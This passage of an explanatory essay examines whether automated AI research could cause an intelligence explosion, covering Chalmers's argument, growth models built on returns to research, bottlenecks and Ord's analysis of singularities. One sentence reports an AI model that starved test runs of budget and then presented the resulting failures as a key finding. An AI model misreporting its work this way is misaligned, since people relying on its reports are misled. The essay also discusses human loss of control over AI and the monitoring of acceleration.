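Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires two abilities, G and H. Systems with more G must be proportionately better at making systems with G, and H must be an ability that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. For example, G might be programming and H might be scientific reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G explodes, and so does H.

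This version avoids the objection that intelligence isn't one thing, but it needs separate evidence for each capacity H. Gains in programming skill might also improve scientific skill while doing little for diplomacy. Chalmers called such correlations an open question and suggested that intelligence might correlate more closely with calculation than with wisdom.

### A society instead of a single mind

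In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject the idea of one machine improving itself. They argue that "human scale" is an unclear standard because human intelligence already belongs to groups. In their account, primates grew more intelligent as their groups grew larger, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no individual could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

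Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from single models. They found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by simulating a debate among several points of view, though nobody trained them to do so. When the researchers strengthened the debate, the models became more accurate. This is evidence about how a single model reasons, and it gives little support to claims about a civilisation of agents.

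In a larger experiment, described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (December 2026), researchers let 936 AI agents choose and run their own studies for 12 weeks while exchanging messages and criticism. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' papers. The agents also tended to settle on minor variations of existing tests. So far, putting many agents together has not produced the new ideas that an intelligence explosion would need.

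Chalmers could accept most of the social view. None of his premises requires AI+ to be a single program, and a society of agents that designed better societies of agents would satisfy the third premise.

The social view matters more for the question of who ends up in control. If many systems with different owners check one another, power may not pass to any single machine. Evans and colleagues want governments to use AI systems to audit companies' AI systems, and companies to do the same to governments', with humans remaining in the loop. People would have to build the institutions for this, and the humans in the loop might not understand the system they were part of, just as the scribe didn't understand his.

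### Brilliant mathematicians that fail at office work

By late 2026 there was evidence to weigh against these arguments. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The model also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the series Chollet began, and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

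The same kinds of model did badly at ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave them tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, so a person would still have had to reject or revise the work. In one task, Astra gave the models it was testing such a small budget that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models.

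*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the employee standard. A model can therefore lead on an index of many benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects.

These failures count less against the first premise than against the claim that AI+ has arrived. Chalmers defined AI by comparison with an average human, who would also fail most of Epoch's tasks. But a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human ought to be able to plan a small experiment.

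The gaps are also closing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026) reported that the best score on a set of real freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months.

The ability that matters most for the third premise is designing AI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test in which agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them on the basis of poor data and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two cases prove little, especially as the reviewers knew that a machine had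 written the papers. But they suggest that skill at problems with checkable answers can improve well ahead of the judgement that open-ended research needs, which counts against a simple version of the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers's guess about wisdom also looks correct. In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra had very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. This is one blogger's opinion, but it fits Epoch's results.

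### Many crossing points

If machines improve this unevenly, it is hard to say when they match human intelligence. If one skill is enough, they matched it when calculators beat people at arithmetic. If the average of all skills counts, the date depends on how much weight each skill gets, and no weighting is obviously correct. If machines have to match people at every skill, they haven't done so yet, and by the time they match people at the last one, they will probably be far ahead at nearly all the others. The first machine to count as AI would then already be AI++ at mathematics, so Chalmers's three stages would not arrive in order.

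In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. It designed and wrote an economics paper that Mollick thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper was also 182 pages long, because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

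A defender of the singularity could define it by one skill and ignore the rest. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading developers thought the singularity had arrived, and defined it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That moment would be a threshold in Chalmers's G, and it could matter enormously even if the machines were still bad at other tasks, such as making charts. If G did grow explosively, the machines might soon design successors without those weaknesses, and the uneven period would be short.

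But designing AI and governing take different skills. A system might be superhuman at forecasting tax revenue, mediocre at drafting a budget, and very bad at predicting which cuts will cause protests. If officials handed over each task when the machine became better at it, they would give up control gradually over many years. They might also hand over the wrong tasks. A minister who hears that a system has solved a famous physics problem may start to trust it about hospital closures, even though nobody has tested it on them.

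## Could automated AI research make progress run away?

Thorstad expects ideas for better AI to get harder to find, while Chalmers expects cleverer machines to find them anyway. Economists who study AI express this disagreement with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. In the model, the answer depends on one number, r, the returns to research effort. If AI systems did all the research on AI, each doubling of software quality would take less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1.

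### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that the model represents. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company uses its best AI system to propose research ideas, write code and run experiments. Running many copies at once in effect gives the company a much larger research staff. This staff finds better algorithms or training data, which the company uses to build a system that is better at research or does the same research on fewer chips. Either way, the effective staff grows again and starts on the next improvement.

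An automated research staff could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the token estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

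Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, so this kind of feedback is not new. But human engineers did most of the design work, and a better tool sped up only part of it. If AI systems did all the work, improving them would speed up all of it. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can deploy an improved system almost immediately, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build.

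### The model

Let A be the quality of AI software. In practice this usually means efficiency, so if A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. Let E be the amount of research labour. The model is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. Doubling research labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. A λ (lambda) below 1 means extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If software quality doubles and research labour stays the same, the growth rate is divided by 2^β. A β (beta) above zero means ideas get harder to find.

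So far the researchers could be human, but once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to run a system, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. An improvement might instead make each copy more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour would still rise in proportion, though they concede this is questionable.

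Replacing E with kA gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. The growth rate is now c × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. This is the same as saying that r, which is λ divided by β, is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the extra labour just offsets the extra difficulty and growth continues at a constant rate.

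Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2.64, but also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2.01. Growth therefore speeds up by a factor of about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about how long training efficiency has recently taken to double. The next three would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and the ninth about 16 days. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

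The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is odd if researchers duplicate one another's work. Other versions of the model cap λ at 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that historical data identify the ratio directly but not λ and β separately. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

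The example is more sensitive to r. With λ at 1 and r at 1.1, the same speed-up would take about five and a half years and require software to become a hundred billion times more efficient. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. If r is only slightly above 1, progress might reach those limits before speeding up much.

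### Estimates of r

The values in the example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort in three fields of AI by counting published papers, then compared it with estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward (0.38 to 2.71), were partly below 1, so the data can't rule out progress that fades in those two fields.

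Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's spending and staff after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If two-thirds of the research input is computing power, as they guess, these figures give an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort was enough to move the estimate from above 1 to below it.

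Both measures leave out some of the research. Language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the work behind them. OpenAI's staff numbers exclude the academics whose work OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the labs. Including it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r.

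The rapid growth of computing power during the years the data cover creates a bias in the other direction, because some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on it. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If computing power stopped growing, as the model assumes, such improvements would help less and r would be lower.

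Other omissions suggest that r could be higher than estimated. Most estimates ignore gains made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. They also treat each capability gain as equivalent to hiring more researchers of the same quality. But a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one, in which case a more capable system adds more than the estimates assume. The estimates also use training efficiency, although the number of copies a company can run depends on running efficiency. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

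Researchers have not measured most of these biases, so there is no good way to correct for them. The estimates make it reasonable to take seriously the possibility that r is above 1, but they are much too imprecise to support a timetable.

### Computing power for experiments

Jones's model can treat labour as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If all the chips were busy, extra researchers would help little unless they could design small experiments that were as informative as large ones. Economists would then call labour and computing power substitutes. If every promising idea needs its own large run, the two are complements, and millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

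Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how readily computing power and researchers substitute for each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it for each researcher. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. The elasticity measures how strongly buyers switch between two inputs when relative prices change, and a value above 1 means that the inputs are substitutes. An intelligence explosion therefore remains possible on this estimate.

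Their other version of the model counts experiments close to the size of the largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. The elasticity in this version was about zero, which makes labour and experiments nearly perfect complements. A runaway would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

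The evidence behind both results is thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and experiments the other 90. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

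A compromise between the two versions would still count against runaway progress. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which extra labour always helps but can't fully make up for a shortage of computing power. If computing power is two-thirds of the research input, they divide every estimate of r by three, which brings all the central estimates below 1.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could support a growing number of them. But companies also use better algorithms to train more powerful models. If useful experiments have to grow with the most powerful model, their number stays the same. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Researchers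 already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover.

A bottleneck could also prevent a runaway while still allowing fast progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies one standard formula and finds that, if labour and computing power are mild complements, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A year of software progress at today's pace would then take about 12 days. That would still count as an intelligence explosion, even though the acceleration would eventually stop.

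### Data

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new internet data will probably appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also be unable to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model make many attempts and learn from the correct ones. AI research partly suits this method, because an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. Biology suits it less well, because feedback from the physical world is slower, noisier and more expensive.

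Runaway progress could therefore be limited to a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues separate the skills that improve algorithms from the broader skills that matter to the rest of the economy, and the feedback loop needs only the first kind. Software could improve at an accelerating rate while the systems remained mediocre at work whose results can't be checked quickly. The minister's decision about hospital closures is an example, since the effects of a bad closure may take years to appear.

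Even a narrow acceleration might be brief. If AI speeds up one part of a training process but not another part that costs the same, it can at most halve the total cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which in its early stages would look just like the start of runaway progress.

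### Tasks that resist automation

The derivation assumed that AI systems do all the research. If people still had to do even a small part, that part could hold up the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which discoveries in one field help the others and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produced a mathematical singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. But economists have little evidence about which research tasks will stay difficult, or how much those tasks would delay everything else.

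In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that divides research into many tasks, of which AI systems can do a growing share but never all. Doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. With the values Tadepalli uses, unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent of them.

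A runaway in this model needs two kinds of progress at once. AI systems have to become capable of more tasks, or the remaining human tasks will limit the pace. They also have to run on less computing power, or the company's fixed stock of chips will support too few copies of them on each task as they take on more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1.

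For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the length of tasks an AI model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and it has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli estimates the return to capability at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the return to efficiency at only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, a runaway occurred in 49 per cent of runs.

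The 49 per cent figure should not be read as a forecast, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. If either is a serious bottleneck, the true chance of a runaway is lower. The model is more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is important to measure. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced a runaway, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

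### Long training runs and crowded research teams

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers are available. The most important is probably the training run, which can last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling takes less than three months. If every doubling needed a full training run, the time between doublings would soon stop shrinking. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model, and more efficient training shortens the run needed to reach a given level of ability. No one has direct evidence of how much time these methods can save. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies how much generation time, the length of one round of AI improving AI, matters.

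Crowding is a more general problem. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 implies that a company with a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no such formula can hold for very large numbers of researchers. He gives the example of a team of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. Adding any number of today's engineers to the team won't double the factory's productivity within ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop the simulator first.

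Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and adds them to the model as a separate input. If this technology improves at least as quickly as research labour grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

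A historical estimate of r below 1 would therefore still rule out a runaway on fixed inputs, but an estimate above 1 would no longer establish one. Human research teams were small enough that a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so the historical record provides little evidence about how millions of AI researchers would work together. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and his argument is mostly about how soon it would happen and how fast it would be.

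AIs doing research would be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, because a new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of education. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The 936 AI agents that kept settling on minor variations of existing tests may have had this problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start repeating one another's work.

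### How close current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration when AI does only part of the research. They define this as progress in AI capabilities that would speed up even if the number of human researchers, computing power and all other outside inputs stayed the same. A software-driven intelligence explosion would require such acceleration.

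The calculation multiplies three effects: how much more research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI capabilities, and how much more capable AI adds to research effort. The product has to exceed 1 for progress to run away. The calculation puts the first effect at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. It puts the second at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third therefore has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to produce a gain of that size.

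Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the estimate spreads the fourfold gain evenly over those points, with the gains compounding.

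Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Gains in engineers' productivity are also larger than the resulting gains in research as a whole, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been increasing. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, thought that newer systems were probably approaching the threshold.

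Cunningham and Whitfill, a co-author of the paper, described the calibration as "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would need figures that mostly only the AI companies have, including how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues could find almost no public data on spending on automated researchers, which would show how much of the research effort now comes from machines.

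## Would runaway progress produce a single moment?

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take only 19 months. If the model held for that long, software quality would become infinite on a particular day, which would be the date of the singularity.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that such growth is harder to achieve than the usual models suggest. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. When a model predicts that one will on a certain date, he takes this as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

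### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. Software that becomes twice as good every year is 1,024 times as good after ten years. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. In Ord's example, a quantity grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the quantity would be about 310 times its original size after a year, but it would still be finite on every future date. Singular growth reaches infinity on a particular date.

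The feedback model in the previous section doesn't distinguish between the last two. It makes the speed of progress depend on a power of software quality, and with that formula all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that other formulas behave differently. Suppose AI researchers drive progress, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number (the logarithm goes up by the same amount every time the number doubles). Growth is then faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

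After deriving this formula, Ord discovered that Kurzweil preferred it. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of a technological singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he found it hard to explain how "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing" could come "from a finite world".

Few formulas fall in this gap, and a little duplication of effort among the researchers could push growth out of it. Ord's stronger reason to expect super-exponential growth without a singularity is that AI improves in rounds.

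### Why the length of a round matters

A microphone placed too close to its own speaker produces a howl because the sound passes through the amplifier repeatedly. If the microphone is 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough. But a round of AI improving AI, whose length Ord calls the generation time, can take months or years, so the individual steps have to be taken into account.

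Suppose each round of improvement takes a month and squares a system's ability, from 10 to 100 to 10,000. After a year its ability would be a one followed by 4,096 zeros, which is still finite, as it would be after any finite number of rounds. To reach infinity by some date, the system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then. That is impossible if every round takes a month, or if rounds get shorter but never fall below some fixed minimum, even one second.

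Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a mathematical singularity. Growth that meets both has one, and growth that fails either does not:

- the lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite time;
- the gains from all the rounds, added together, exceed every limit.

Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on meet the first condition because they never add up to more than one year. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to meet it. A thousand of them take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total eventually passes any number of years.

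The second condition is easy to meet. On a graph of ability against time, the rounds form a staircase, with each step's height showing the gain in ability and its width showing the time taken. Taller steps make the staircase steeper, but it can become vertical only if the steps keep getting narrower. The steps don't have to get taller, and can even get shorter, as long as they do so slowly enough.

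Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies ability A by 2 to the power A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, so the rounds shorten very slightly faster, but each adds only 1/n to ability. Only the second case has a singularity. Starting from an ability of 1, the first case reaches a number 620 digits long in about 25 months. The second takes about 101 years to reach infinity, and after 99 years it has gained only about 415. Knowing whether growth has a singularity therefore does little to show how soon it would change the world.

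Shrinking doubling times don't guarantee a singularity either. If monthly rounds multiply ability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from a month to half a month to a quarter, and so on towards zero. But each round still takes a month, so ability remains finite at every date. The 19-month total in Chan and colleagues' example is a real limit only if the rounds of improvement can get shorter along with the doubling times.

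### Solomonoff's four years

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined artificial computer scientists speeding up the development of the computers they run on. Ord uses a simplified version in which computing speed has been doubling every two years when AI systems take over the research behind it. The next doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the one after that takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The whole series, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., adds up to four years.

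Now suppose that each round takes at least one month, or at least six, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of the starting speed.

| Time since the start | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 16 |
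| 5 years | – | about 260,000 | 64 |

With either minimum, nothing special happens at four years, and growth becomes an ordinary exponential, with speed doubling every month or every six months. The three cases are identical for the first three and a half years, so an observer with perfect records up to that point could not tell them apart. Ord concludes that, in AI research too, measurements over a limited period can't establish whether a singularity lies ahead without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, because part of the missing information is how far these can fall.

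Solomonoff's own, more complicated model assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that people spent a constant amount each year on artificial scientists. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the initial price, the model reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years.

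Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He expected the scientific community to grow about a hundredfold over 11 years, and compared the effect to a century of inventions, from cars to lasers, arriving in a single year. This would be an enormous shock, but it wouldn't require anything to become infinite.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, while improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and organise its work, in seconds. But this fast loop improves only a small part of the system. If the underlying model stayed the same, the system would probably soon run out of useful changes to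 make to its scaffold.

If each round of improvement takes some minimum time and raises ability by a constant proportion, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. At first, human research produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI systems take over the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth at machine speed would be linear.

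Runaway progress could stop far below the highest possible intelligence, either at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because of some weakness in the system that started it. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments to learn about the world.

The growth curve in this account bends several times, and each bend could be mistaken for the singularity. Growth speeds up when machines begin to replace human researchers, stops accelerating when rounds reach their minimum length, and slows near the ceiling. Years might separate these changes, and an observer near the first might not know how far away the others were.

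### Infinite on one scale, 100 per cent on another

Some quantities can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which is how long a system works on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system files tax returns and makes a mistake on one return in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The average time between mistakes grows, and becomes infinite if the system stops making them. Meanwhile, the share of returns it gets right rises from 90 per cent to 99, then 99.9 and finally 100.

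A coordinate singularity is an infinity that depends on how physicists describe a system. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, the image Altman and Musk chose for the technological singularity. Physicists took decades to establish that his choice of coordinates had caused the infinity.

METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has a similar weakness. The measure could in principle go to infinity if a system perfectly completed every task of the kind being tested. That system might still be unable to learn new skills on the job, and other systems might be able to solve much harder problems.

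Other changes of scale make growth look faster or slower without removing a singularity. Chess is one of Thorstad's examples of linear gains, and Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, calls the Elo rating the natural measure of chess skill. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 per cent. If chess skill were measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, programs whose ratings rose linearly would have improved exponentially.

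Ord argues that taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into ordinary growth but cannot remove a true singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. A scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, can remove it. Anyone who predicts such a singularity should therefore say which quantity would grow without limit and whether more of it would also bring more of the abilities people care about.

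### A date that depends on luck

The models so far assume steady progress, but the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds chance to the feedback model. Ideas arrive at random, each improves the software by a fixed percentage, and better software makes the next idea likely to arrive sooner. Whether an explosion happens in this model still depends on whether r is above 1, but there is now a range of possible dates when progress could become infinite, instead of a single date.

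The range depends on the size of the ideas. Li and colleagues use an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months and the same returns to research as Chan and colleagues. They also ask how soon a monitor could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either one for the other. The table gives their results in months.

| Improvement from each idea | Average infinite date | 90 per cent range | Average time to detect acceleration | Average time left after detection |
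|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the date is fairly predictable and the warning comes early. If it depends on a few huge breakthroughs, the date could fall almost anywhere between seven months and nearly five years away, and the warning would come about nine days ahead on average. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, partly because there is no agreed way to count ideas. The detection times are also optimistic, because the monitor receives every idea as it arrives and is given both the initial rate and how fast the rate would rise in an explosion. Real observers have to rely on papers, product launches and incomplete records.

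Li and colleagues prove that in their model, uncertainty about the date of the explosion shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. With doubling-sized ideas, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90 per cent range is about 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is roughly two to seven months when doublings are expected to take a month, and two to seven weeks when they are expected to take a week.

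To have a 95 per cent chance of completing a 12-month response in time, people would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so they would already be late.

Uncertainty about r has a larger effect. For illustration, Li and colleagues use a wide range of values based on the estimate for computer vision. Among the cases where r is above 1 and an explosion is certain, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15 per cent take more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because r could be so close to 1 that the explosion takes almost any length of time.

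Even without chance or uncertainty about r, the date when progress becomes infinite shifts by more than two months depending on what a "doubling time" of 4.5 months means. If it describes the initial pace, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months, because progress speeds up along the way, and the date is 16.65 months away. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the date is 19.00 months away.

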